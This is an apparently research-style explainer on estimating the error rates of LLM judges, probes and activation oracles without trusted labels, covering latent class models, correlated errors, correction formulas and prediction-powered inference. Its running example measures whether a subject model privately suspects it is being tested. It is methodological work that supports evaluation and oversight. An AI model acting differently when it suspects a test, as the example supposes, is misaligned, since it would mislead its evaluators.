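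A majority vote looks excellent if the judges' errors are independent. The last row of the table instead assumes an error correlation of 0.39, the average among Kohli's nine judges. Most of the benefit of voting then disappears, as it did for Kohli's own majority vote.

### Counting unknowns against data

If two labellers give yes-or-no answers, each item falls into one of four patterns: both yes, both no, or one of the two ways to disagree. The four shares add up to one, so only three are independent. But there are five unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each labeller. Many combinations of error rates would therefore produce the same four shares. For example, no one could work out the accuracy of either of Liu and colleagues' two judges from their pass-or-fail decisions alone.

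In 1980, Hui and Walter avoided this problem by using two populations. Lewis and Torgerson (2012) explain in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* that two tests in two populations give six numbers. If the tests' error rates are the same in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two prevalences and four error rates. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives the general rule that *R* tests need at least *R*/(2^(*R*−1) − 1) populations, so two tests need two and three tests need only one.

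*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three assumptions that the method needs in addition to enough numbers: the prevalence differs between populations, each test's error rates are the same across populations, and the tests err independently. If the prevalences are nearly equal, the second population adds almost no information, and the estimates become very unstable.

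An interpretability team could try the method with a probe and a judge as the two labellers, using evaluation transcripts as one population and everyday transcripts as the other. Suppose half of the evaluation transcripts and a tenth of the everyday ones contain a suspicion, and both labellers have 80% sensitivity and specificity in both populations. If their errors are independent, the method recovers all of these values. But everyday transcripts without a suspicion may be easier to label correctly, because few everyday requests look like tests. If specificity is 90% on everyday transcripts and still 80% on evaluations, the method estimates that 65% of the evaluation transcripts contain a suspicion, rather than the true 50%. The fit is perfect in both cases, because the method has six unknowns and only six numbers to match.

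Gastwirth and Sinclair applied the Hui–Walter method to 411 American trials for burglary and car theft in which both the jury and the presiding judge had given a verdict. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers* (Spencer, 2008) reports their estimates that juries acquitted 19.2% of guilty defendants and courtroom judges convicted no innocent ones. The second estimate had a standard error of 0.399, so the true rate could have been far above zero. Spencer also doubts the method's assumptions, because weak evidence can mislead both judge and jury.

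### Recovering error rates from three judges

Three judges giving yes-or-no answers can produce eight patterns, whose frequencies sum to one, so one population supplies seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. Latent class models estimate these unknowns by treating the truth as a hidden class that explains the observed answers.

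Let *p* be the prevalence, *m*₁ the share of items that judge 1 marks positive, and *J*₁ that judge's Youden's J. Let *q*₁₂ be the covariance between judges 1 and 2, which is the share of items they both mark positive minus *m*₁*m*₂. For the three-way association *T*, code each answer as 1 or 0, subtract that judge's average, multiply the three results, and average over all items. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the equations that hold when errors are independent:

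*q*₁₂ = *p*(1 − *p*)*J*₁*J*₂, and likewise for the other two pairs

*T* = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)*J*₁*J*₂*J*₃

The first equation holds because independent judges agree more often than chance only because both respond to the truth. *T* measures how lopsided the answers are. It is zero when half the items are truly positive. If the judges are better than chance, it is positive when fewer than half are.

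To solve for the prevalence, divide *T*² by the product of the three covariances. The judges' accuracies cancel, leaving *R* = (1 − 2*p*)²/[*p*(1 − *p*)], which rearranges to:

*p*(1 − *p*) = 1/(4 + *R*)

*J*₁² = *q*₁₂*q*₁₃/[*q*₂₃*p*(1 − *p*)]

Sensitivity of judge 1 = *m*₁ + (1 − *p*)*J*₁

Specificity of judge 1 = 1 − *m*₁ + *pJ*₁

Suppose the prevalence is 0.30 and judges A, B and C each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, so that each J is 0.60. Out of 1,000 items, each judge marks 380 positive on average, and both judges in any pair mark the same 220 positive. Every covariance is therefore 0.22 − 0.38² = 0.0756, and *T* is about 0.0181. *R* is then 0.762 and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.21, so the prevalence is either 0.30 or 0.70. At 0.70 the judges would be wrong more often than right, so if we assume they do better than chance, the prevalence is 0.30. Each J is then √(0.0756/0.21) = 0.60,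 which matches the value we assumed.

In practice, researchers usually use a procedure that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which also works with more judges and more than two answers. It alternates between guessing the labels and estimating the error rates:

1. Give each item a starting probability *w* of being truly positive, for example 1 if most judges marked it positive and 0 otherwise.
2. Estimate the prevalence as the average *w*. Estimate each judge's sensitivity as the share of positive answers when each item counts in proportion to *w*, and the false positive rate as the same share when each item counts in proportion to 1 − *w*.
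3. Use these estimates and Bayes' rule to calculate a new *w* for each item from the answers it received.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the example, the majority vote marks 34.2% of items positive. The next pass lowers the estimated prevalence to 33.1%, because an item with two positive answers and one negative no longer counts as certainly positive. Further passes bring it to the correct 30%.

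### What happens when two judges share errors

Now suppose A and B make some of the same mistakes, while C's errors remain independent of theirs. All three keep the same error rates, but the covariance between A and B rises by 0.05 within both the true positives and the true negatives. A and B now both wrongly flag 63 of the 700 true negatives, up from 28. The correlation between their errors is 0.31, which is not unusual for two language models.

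The three-judge equations now give a prevalence of 0.34. They put J at 0.75 for A and B and at 0.45 for C, when the true value is 0.60 for all three. The model can fit the extra agreement between A and B only by overestimating the accuracy of both. C agrees with A and B less than they agree with each other, so the estimate of its accuracy is too low.

The error is larger for individual items. When A and B mark an item positive and C marks it negative, the model gives it a 91% chance of being truly positive, but only 45% of such items are. C is the most useful judge in that disagreement because its errors are independent, yet the model gives it the least weight.

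More data would not expose the problem, because the wrong estimates reproduce all eight patterns exactly. So do many others. Each row below assumes a different amount of overlap between A and B and fits the same answers perfectly:

| Assumed error correlation, A and B | Prevalence | J of A and B | J of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| **0.19** | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| **0.31 (true value)** | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
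| **0.39** | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Depending on the assumption, C is either the worst judge or the best.

Adding judges helps only partly. Four judges supply 15 independent frequencies, and estimating the prevalence and error rates uses nine of them. The remaining six are too few to estimate every possible dependence between judges, because each of the six pairs can have one covariance among the true positives and another among the true negatives, making 12 in all. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that with few tests, measures of fit may not distinguish between models with different forms of dependence, even though choosing the wrong form biases the estimates.

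Some recent software for combining language-model judges still relies on independence. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) estimates each judge's reliability from the ratings alone and gives reliable judges more weight, assuming that ratings are independent once the item's quality is fixed. On three benchmarks, its scores correlated better with human ratings than scores from the other score aggregators Ahn tested did, so weighting can be useful even if the assumption is doubtful. But two judges with the same bias would get extra weight for agreeing, so a good overall correlation with human ratings doesn't validate the estimated reliabilities.

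### Medical data with a known truth

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, checked the three-test model on data from 666 subjects who had taken three hearing tests and whose true status was also available. The model, which did not use the true status, estimated that 54% had impaired hearing. The true figure was 42%. Spencer's comparison of the error rates shows how flattering the model was:

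| | False positives, true | False positives, estimated | Misses, true | Misses, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test 1** | 40.1% | 12.9% | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| **Test 2** | 36.0% | 13.3% | 37.5% | 23.8% |
| **Test 3** | 53.7% | 31.2% | 24.9% | 10.2% |

The tests were poor, with a J between about 0.21 and 0.27, but the model estimated a respectable J of between 0.59 and 0.71. It also estimated at least a 78% chance of impairment for anyone with two or more positive results out of three. Diagnosing all of those people as impaired would wrongly flag 42% of people with normal hearing and miss 30% of those with impaired hearing. A statistical test decisively rejected independence, but Pepe and Janes could run it only because they knew who was impaired.

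*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) says researchers should justify their assumptions about dependence with a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work. The working paper version is harsher and cautions against latent class analysis in general.

Spencer describes a similar failure in a survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates. Researchers asked in three ways whether the graduates had ever received a failing or near-failing grade, and then checked the university's records. The model estimated that the question about ever getting a D or an F missed 2.1% of those who had, but the records showed that it missed 26.2%. Presumably, people who had forgotten a bad grade or wished to hide it left it out of all their answers. Asking one person three questions does not produce three independent measurements, and the same may be true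 of giving one judge three prompts.

Uebersax gave a theoretical reason for this optimism in 1988. The model's hidden class is fitted to explain the agreement among the tests, and their errors are then measured against that class instead of the truth. If the truth has no further influence on the results once the hidden class is fixed, the estimated error rates can't exceed the true ones. That condition fails in the three-judge example, where A and B look better than they are but C looks worse.

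Researchers can instead model the dependence, for example by giving each patient a hidden trait, such as disease severity, that makes several tests more likely to be positive. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, tested this on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 500 patients who took five tests. Four of the tests resembled blood tests that tended to miss the same patients, and the fifth resembled a culture, with independent errors and a specificity of 99%.

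When the model wrongly assumed that all the errors were independent, its 95% intervals for the culture's specificity contained the true value in only 8.3% of the datasets. The model underestimated the specificity of the one test whose errors were independent, as in the three-judge example. A model that allowed for the dependence produced intervals that contained the true value 96.9% of the time. Treating the culture as a perfect reference was even worse, because the intervals for the blood tests' specificity then never contained the true value.

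Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence between tests even when it is uncertain, because doing so reduced precision only slightly in their simulations. But they specified in advance which four tests might share errors and that the culture did not. With language-model judges, we rarely know which one doesn't share the others' errors.

The choice of statistical model can also greatly affect estimates from real data. In an example from Lewis and Torgerson with 200 subjects and three tests, the estimated prevalence is 36.2% if the model allows two of the tests to share errors and 18.3% if it assumes independence. Yet *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014), a review of 64 studies, found that most applications assumed independence and that a substantial share reported nothing that would let readers check the model. *Detecting departures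 from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* says that researchers should ideally specify in advance which tests share errors, based on how the tests work. This is difficult for two language models, because even having the same developer is only weak evidence that they make the same mistakes.

### Asking one judge many times

Asking one judge the same question ten times is easier than finding ten judges. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, studied what the repeated judgments add. Seven open models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model judged every item ten times under each of three prompts, and human labels served as the ground truth.

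On the balanced half of the benchmark, two answers to the same item had a correlation of between 0.50 and 0.93 among items with the same true status. By the formula that reduced Kohli's nine judges to about two, ten answers were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Asking more often hardly helps, since for gpt-oss-20b ten answers were equivalent to 1.21 independent ones and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 1.24.

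A standard latent class model treats the ten answers as independent. Most judges tend to give the same answer each time, so the number of positive answers is usually close to zero or ten. The model wrongly counts this consistency as accuracy. It underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, typically by 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the true value.

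Zhang and Martinez used a beta-binomial model, in which each item has its own chance of a positive answer. That chance is drawn from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The distribution's average is the judge's sensitivity for items that are truly positive and its false positive rate for items that are truly negative. One extra parameter, the correlation between answers, sets how much the chance varies from item to item. Estimating that correlation along with the error rates generally requires at least five answers per item. With four, two different sets of error rates can fit equally well.

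On the balanced data, the new model's intervals for prevalence and for wrongly accepted answers contained the true value about 90% of the time, but the intervals for wrongly accepted answers were on average 0.53 wide, more than half the possible range. The model also depends on a good judge. Its estimate of prevalence was off by an average of 2.7 percentage points when the judge's J was above 0.8, and by 33.5 points when it was below 0.2. In all seven cases where J was zero or negative, the judge had no reference answer, and a judge of unwritten suspicions has none either.

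The beta-binomial model can't fully correct for very consistent mistakes. In simulations with a true prevalence of 30% and a correlation of 0.90, it overestimated prevalence by about 8 points even with ten answers per item. A majority vote and a single answer were equally far off. A judge that gives the same wrong answer ten times produces the same data as one that is right ten times, so repetition mainly reveals inconsistent mistakes.

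### Bounds that do not assume independence

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that the judges' answers contain no information about prevalence if researchers assume nothing about shared errors. Without such an assumption, each pattern of answers could be as common among the true positives, and among the true negatives, as it is in the observed data. Combining the two groups would then reproduce the data whatever their sizes, so any prevalence from 0% to 100% fits.

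The proof works for any number of judges. Nine judges supply 511 numbers, but there are 1,023 unknowns: the prevalence and the rates of each possible set of answers among true positives and among true negatives. Assuming that positive answers are at least as common among true positives as among true negatives doesn't help, because the proof uses a case where they are equally common. If a method always gives an interval, and the interval contains the true prevalence 95% of the time whatever the dependence between the judges, then it must return the whole range from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

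Outside information about the judges can narrow the range. Suppose a validation study shows that a judge's sensitivity is at least *a* and its specificity at least *b*, and the judge marks a share *m* of the items positive. The true positives alone must contribute at least *pa* to *m*, so *p* can't exceed *m*/*a*. And *m* can't exceed *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*), the value it would have if the judge caught every true positive and had the highest permitted false positive rate. Together, these give:

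(*m* + *b* − 1)/*b* ≤ *p* ≤ *m*/*a*

Chen and colleagues applied this to 1,000 responses that experts had checked for toxicity, of which 65% were toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2%, with a sensitivity of 79.5% and a specificity of 87.1%, which puts the prevalence between 49.7% and 70.7%. Adding GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 did not narrow this range. If the researchers had stored only the number of positive votes for each response, the range would have been 34.8% to 73.1%, because a vote from Claude-2, a weak judge, would have counted as much as one from GPT-4. Storing each judge's answer by name avoids this problem and takes almost no extra effort.

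The range is wide partly because the bounds use GPT-4's error rates only as guaranteed minimums. If the rates are exact, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a prevalence of 65%. This correction uses only one judge, so it requires no assumption about shared errors.

Knowing the judge's error rates exactly is not enough to determine a probe's sensitivity. In the worked example, the judge's 130 positive labels include 85 true positives, and its 870 negative labels include the other 15. If the probe's errors are independent of the judge's, the probe flags about 79 transcripts from the first group and 56 from the second. Without assuming independence, we don't know how many of these flags are correct. They could include from 34 to 94 of the 100 true positives, so the probe's sensitivity could be between 34% and 94%. The true value in the example is 90%.

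A compromise is to state how much dependence between the judges is plausible and report every estimate compatible with it. Ameur and colleagues do this with the three-judge equations by letting the observed covariances and *T* differ from their expected values under independence by up to a stated amount. In their simulated example, the true success rate is 52.5% and the estimate under independence is 50.2%. Allowing for half of the actual dependence gives a range of 45.7% to 54.7%, and allowing for all of it gives 41.3% to 59.7%.

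The three judges' answers can't determine the permitted overlap, since every row of the earlier table fits those answers perfectly. Ameur and colleagues say it should come from outside evidence, such as human labels, or from a range that the researchers register in advance. If researchers have neither, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting the estimate under independence with a curve that shows how it changes as the overlap grows, and not ranking the systems. This is a good rule for interpretability too. Published error correlations between language models could suggest a starting range, though most come from exam questions.

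### Using the interpretability method as a labeller

A probe and two judges make three labellers, so the equations could in principle give the probe's sensitivity and specificity without any trusted labels. The probe would then help to determine the labels it is scored against, which causes incorporation bias if those labels are set by majority vote. Suppose the probe and both judges each have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, their errors are independent, and the prevalence is 30%. Scored against a majority vote that includes its own answers, the probe appears to have a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.9%. The Dawid–Skene procedure can start from the same vote, but its later passes allow for the probe's influence on the labels and bring both figures back to 80%.

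That result depends on all three sets of errors being independent, and two judges that read the same transcript will probably share some mistakes. If A and B in the earlier example are two such judges and C is the probe, the probe's J appears to be 0.45 instead of 0.60. But if the researchers trained the probe on A's labels, A and the probe may be the pair that shares mistakes. The probe's J could then appear to be 0.75, and B would look poor. Assuming independence can therefore undervalue a probe that adds new evidence and overvalue one that copies a judge.

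Including the interpretability method as a third labeller also assumes that all three labellers are detecting the same condition. The hidden class is whatever best explains their agreement. Suppose a subject model suspects a test in 100 transcripts but reveals its suspicion in writing in only 60. Two judges that read the text will mostly agree about those 60, so the hidden class will tend to correspond to written suspicion rather than all suspicion. If the probe correctly detects suspicion in some of the other 40, those detections will tend to count as false positives.

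According to Lewis and Torgerson, independence is a reasonable assumption only if the tests rely on different biology, as a blood test and an examination of the organs do. The closest equivalent in interpretability would be combining a judge that reads the text, a probe that reads activations and an experiment that changes something inside the model. These would be less likely to make the same mistakes. But labellers that use such different evidence are also more likely to measure different things. Even if their errors were independent, the estimated sensitivity would then refer to a hidden class that matches none of the target conditions the researchers intended.

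## Correcting with a small set of trusted labels

Trusted labels remove the doubt about what a hidden class represents, because researchers decide in advance what the labels record. But they are expensive, so a study might have 200 of them alongside thousands of labels from a judge. Researchers can measure the judge's error rates on those 200 items and use the rates to correct its totals on other items. This works only if the judge errs at the same rates on the other items. Researchers can avoid that assumption by collecting the trusted labels on a random sample of the items they are evaluating. However, for many claims about a model's internals, nobody can produce a trusted label for a randomly chosen item.

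### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Suppose an activation oracle answers 1,000 questions in free text, and a judge marks 62% of the answers right. On a separate set of answers with trusted labels, the judge had a sensitivity (*S*) of 0.85 and a specificity (*C*) of 0.90. Finding the oracle's true accuracy, *p*, takes only the first step of Staquet's correction, with shares in place of counts. The share of answers that the judge marks right is:

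*m* = *pS* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *C*) = (1 − *C*) + *p*(*S* + *C* − 1)

An oracle that was never right would still score 10% with this judge, and each extra point of true accuracy adds 0.75 points to the score. To recover the true accuracy, subtract the 10% and divide by 0.75:

*p* = (*m* + *C* − 1)/(*S* + *C* − 1)

This gives 0.52/0.75, or 69%. The denominator is Youden's J for the judge. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from screening test results.

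Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply this correction to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that the uncorrected score is too high when the true accuracy is below (1 − *C*)/(2 − *S* − *C*) and too low when it is above. For the judge in the example, that threshold is 40%. An oracle that is right 20% of the time would score 25%, and one that is right 69% of the time would score 62%, so uncorrected scores make oracles look more alike than they are.

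The correction still works if the share of right answers differs between the trusted set and the set being corrected, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Lee and colleagues tested it on human votes about which of two chatbots gave the better answer, and their 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But they measured the judge's error rates on a random sample of the comparisons they then corrected, so the rates in the two sets could differ only by chance.

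### When error rates do not carry over

Now suppose that the wrong answers in the separate set were mostly clumsy, while the oracle's are fluent and specific. The judge might reject only 75% of the oracle's wrong answers instead of 90%. The oracle's true accuracy would then be (0.62 − 0.25)/0.60, or 62%, almost exactly the uncorrected score. A researcher couldn't tell from its marks on the new answers that the judge's specificity had changed, so they would still use the old value and report 69%, which is less accurate than the uncorrected score.

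Using error rates measured on one set of items to correct results on another is called transport. Ameur and colleagues give the exact bias that it causes in large samples. Let *S*₀ and *C*₀ be the rates that researchers measured, and let *S* and *C* be the judge's true rates on the items they are correcting. Then:

Bias = [*p*(*S* − *S*₀) + (1 − *p*)(*C*₀ − *C*)]/(*S*₀ + *C*₀ − 1)

In the example, the bias is 0.383 × 0.15/0.75, or 7.7 percentage points, the gap between 69.3% and 61.7%. If the better of two oracles truly leads by *d*, the corrected scores rank them in the wrong order when the other oracle's bias is larger by more than *d*.

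A judge's error rates can vary widely even within one benchmark. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges that decided whether web-browsing agents had completed their tasks. The judges' sensitivity was between 0.84 and 0.88 on the shortest third of the agents' records, but between 0.18 and 0.48 on the longest third. An agent that usually takes more steps would therefore get less credit for its successes.

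The same researchers then built a partly simulated benchmark with four agents and ran it 250 times. They corrected every agent's score with the same sensitivity and specificity, using the exact average rates to avoid sampling noise. The largest bias was still 24.5 percentage points. The 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time, and the corrected scores never put all four agents in the right order. Using the judge's exact error rates for each kind of record reduced the average error from 16.8 points to 1.8, so almost all of the failure came from transport, that is, from applying the average rates to every agent.

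Researchers could measure the judge's error rate separately for each kind of item, but they would need many trusted labels. In a simulation with 48 combinations of length, task and tool use, 600 trusted labels adequately covered combinations that made up only 21% of the items. Even with 4,800 labels, the average error was 7.7 points. Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote can increase or reduce the bias, because it makes the judge more accurate on items it usually gets right and less accurate on those it usually gets wrong.

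Transport of a judge's error rates may fail most often when researchers have just improved the method they are testing. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) compared successive versions of a coding agent, using software tests to determine whether each attempt had succeeded. On the same task, judges were more likely to accept a failed patch if it came from a more capable agent. If better oracles likewise produce more convincing mistakes, a judge's specificity measured on an old oracle's answers will overestimate its specificity on a better oracle's answers.

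### A comparison that gets worse with correction

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied transport with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, that answered questions from the MMLU-Pro exam. Two larger models judged whether each answer's reasoning, shown without the final choice, led to the right option. The exam's answer key supplied the trusted labels. To imitate a team that reuses old labels for a new model, Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers and used them to correct both models' scores.

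On the biology questions, Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The table gives each estimate of that difference in percentage points:

| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge's J on Gemma 3's answers** | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| **Judge's J on Qwen's answers** | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| **No correction** | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| **Correction with rates from Qwen's answers** | −33.0 | −21.8 |
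| **Correction with each model's own rates** | −0.2 | −6.6 |

The uncorrected scores already wrongly ranked Qwen above Gemma, and the correction made the error much larger. The 95% intervals for the corrected differences excluded zero, so a reader would have confidently concluded that Qwen was better. Mistral Large had passed 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Using Qwen's rates for both models meant treating most of Gemma's rejected right answers as wrong. With these rates, the formula from Ameur and colleagues puts Gemma's accuracy about 46 points too low. The actual estimate was 24%, compared with a true accuracy of 77%.

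Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. This would have exposed the problem in biology, where the intervals clearly excluded zero. But the correction also failed in mathematics, even though the intervals there included zero. The two models were only 0.3 points apart, but the corrected scores put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 points behind with the other, and the confidence intervals for both gaps excluded zero.

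Close comparisons are especially vulnerable to shifts in the judge's error rates. Li shows that if such a shift moves the new version's uncorrected score by *δ*, the corrected comparison is wrong by *δ*/*J*. Suppose *J* is 0.5, the new version is truly 2 points better, and *δ* is 3 points. The uncorrected comparison gives a lead of 4 points, and the corrected one gives 8. Across 20 pairs of coding agents, using the old version's error rates raised the comparison's average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase may be sampling noise, which the correction also magnifies.

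### Weak judges and silent judges

Even when the error rates carry over, a weak judge makes the correction imprecise. The judge's score changes by only *J* points for each point of true accuracy, so recovering the true accuracy means dividing by *J*. This divides the chance errors by *J* as well, and the variance by *J*². Lee and colleagues give the full formula, in which *N* is the number of answers with only the judge's marks, *N*₁ is the number of right answers with trusted labels and *N*₀ is the number of wrong ones:

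Variance = [*m*(1 − *m*)/*N* + *p*²*S*(1 − *S*)/*N*₁ + (1 − *p*)²*C*(1 − *C*)/*N*₀]/*J*²

Correction turns a chance error of 2 points in the judge's score into 2.7 points when J is 0.75, and into 22 points when J is 0.09. This is why correcting with each model's own rates was so uninformative in Fiedler's biology study, where Mistral Large's interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Having the judge mark more answers reduces only the first term in the brackets. The other two depend on the trusted labels.

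Researchers can reduce the variance without labelling more answers if they can choose how many right and wrong answers to label. For the judge in the example, the rule that Lee and colleagues derived would assign about twice as many trusted labels to right answers as to wrong ones.

Very small sets of trusted labels can produce impossible estimates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the estimate of the judge's specificity on one film catalogue used only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this instability by limiting the judge's error rates to a plausible range while estimating all the unknown quantities together. This lowers the variance but introduces some bias if the range is wrong. The improvement was modest, with an average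 squared error up to about 9% lower than that of the standard methods. A version with separate ranges for different levels of judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%.

A judge may also report no positives. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated check on a food-ordering agent that flagged none of 100 conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. When *m* = 0, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is *C* − 1, which is at most zero, so the corrected rate is zero or negative for any judge that does better than chance.

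Zhang and colleagues conclude that when a check finds no defects, this places no limit on the true defect rate. This is right if the check's sensitivity could be zero, but too strong if researchers know the sensitivity. If the check were known to catch 20% of defective conversations, finding none in 100 would make a defect rate above about 15% unlikely. In this case the sensitivity was close to zero, because the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. The language model behind it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check did not use any of these notes. A judge that looks for written signs of suspicion would also miss the suspicions of a subject model that never writes them down, and no correction to the judge's total could reveal them.

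### Checking a random sample of the same items

Suppose researchers instead have a reliable reviewer check a random 200 of the oracle's 1,000 answers. If the judge's specificity on these answers is 0.90, the reviewer will find about 139 of the 200 right on average, while the judge marks 124 right. The judge's score is 7.3 points too low on the sample, so the researchers add 7.3 points to its overall score of 62% and get 69%. If the specificity is 0.75, the reviewer will find only about 123 right. The judge's score is then 0.3 points too high, and the corrected estimate is still 62% after rounding. Both estimates are correct, and the researchers didn't need to know the judge's specificity to calculate them.

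This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023:

Estimate = judge's average on the unchecked items + average of (trusted label − judge's label) on the checked items

The estimate adds the judge's average over all items and subtracts its average over the checked items. Because the checked items are a random sample, these two averages cancel in expectation, leaving the average trusted label. A judge that labeled items at random would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it.

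For the same reason, shared errors don't bias the estimate. To measure a probe's sensitivity, researchers need two totals: the number of transcripts that truly contain a suspicion, and the number of those that the probe flags. They can estimate each from the judge's labels and then adjust it using the sample. The table does this for the second total, using the flawed probe and the judge from the example with 1,000 transcripts and a random sample of 200:

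| | Independent errors | Greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| **Both probe and judge positive, per 1,000** | 78.75 | 130 |
| **Both probe and judge positive, in the sample** | 15.75 | 26 |
| **Truly positive and flagged by the probe, in the sample** | 18 | 18 |
| **Adjustment per 1,000** | +11.25 | −40 |
| **Estimated true positives flagged, per 1,000** | 90 | 90 |

The first total is 100 in both cases, because the judge marks 26 of the sample positive and 20 truly are. The probe's estimated sensitivity is therefore 90%, which is correct. Staquet's correction gave 154% when the overlap was greatest.

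These are average counts, and real samples vary. A sample of 200 would contain only about 20 true suspicions. If the probe flagged 18 of them, the trusted labels alone would give a 95% interval for the probe's recall from about 70% to 97%. The judge's labels can narrow this interval somewhat, but the small number of true suspicions still limits how precise the estimate can be.

PPI++, a refined version of PPI, lets researchers choose how much weight to give the judge. They start with the average trusted label in the sample and add *λ* times the difference between the judge's average on the unchecked items and its average on the checked ones. Setting *λ* to 1 gives basic PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's labels. The best *λ* depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the trusted ones, and it is near zero when the two are unrelated.

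Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples when both use a random sample of the same items. For the oracle with 69% accuracy, 200 checked answers and 800 unchecked ones, the variance formulas give these 95% intervals:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| **Rogan–Gladen** | ±7.7 points |
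| **Trusted labels alone** | ±6.4 points |
| **Basic PPI** | ±6.0 points |
| **PPI with the best weight** | ±4.9 points |

In this example, a researcher who used the Rogan–Gladen correction would do worse than one who ignored the judge.

PPI also did better in Fiedler's biology study, where it was the only method to give the right sign. But its estimates for the two judges were +14.9 and +13.7 points when the true difference was +4.8, and most of its intervals did not contain the true value. With such weak judges, PPI relies mainly on the trusted labels. Both estimates used trusted labels from the same random third of the questions, so an unlucky sample could have pushed them in the same direction.

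*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) is more reassuring. On real judge data, its PPI-based significance tests kept the rate of false discoveries at the intended level.

### Checking some items more often than others

Researchers can check different items with different probabilities, provided that they fix the probabilities in advance and record them. They then weight each checked item's adjustment by the inverse of its probability, so an adjustment counts ten times if the item had a 0.1 probability of being checked and twice if it had a 0.5 probability. This is called inverse-probability weighting, or augmented inverse-probability weighting when researchers combine it with a prediction for every item, such as the judge's label. Ameur and colleagues show that the augmented estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as the prediction for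 an item never uses that item's own trusted label. In their four-agent benchmark, its largest bias was below 0.3 percentage points.

This lets a reviewer concentrate on disagreements without the bias of discrepant resolution. With the earlier error correlation of 0.3, the probe and the judge disagree on 75 of the 1,000 transcripts, both flag 95, and neither flags 830. The reviewer could check every disagreement, half of the transcripts that both flag and a tenth of those that neither flags, or about 205 transcripts. On average, the reviewer would find 15 true suspicions among the disagreements, 40 among the checked transcripts that both flag and 0.5 among the checked transcripts that neither flags. Weighting these counts by 1, 2 and 10 to account for the sampling rates gives 100, the correct total.

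However, a few heavily weighted items can dominate the result. The reviewer has about a 59% chance of finding none of the five suspicions that the probe and the judge both missed. Assuming typical results in the other groups, the probe's estimated sensitivity is about 95% if the reviewer finds none and about 86% if the reviewer finds one. The estimate is right on average over many samples, but any single sample will be off by several points.

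Carefully choosing each item's probability of being checked may not help much. The ideal rule checks items more often when the judge's label leaves more doubt about the truth, but in a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, checking every item with the same probability increased the variance by only 7.7%. Deciding in advance when to stop matters more. When the team recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after every item, all the intervals in a run contained the true value in only 53.5% of runs. Intervals designed for repeated looks did so in 99.5% of runs, but they were wider.

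### How many trusted labels a judge can save

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved a limit on how much a judge can reduce the need for trusted labels. If the judge's labels have correlation *ρ* with the trusted labels, no unbiased method that uses only these two sets of labels can do better than 1/(1 − *ρ*²) times as many trusted labels would alone. With a correlation of 0.5, the judge is worth at most a third more trusted labels, however many items it marks.

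They then showed that if the judge is right about the answers no more often than the evaluated model is right about the questions, *ρ*² is at most one half, so the judge can save at most half the trusted labels. For example, if an oracle is right 90% of the time, a judge that passed every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but its labels would carry no information. A judge with the same accuracy and real skill can save some trusted labels, but still no more than half.

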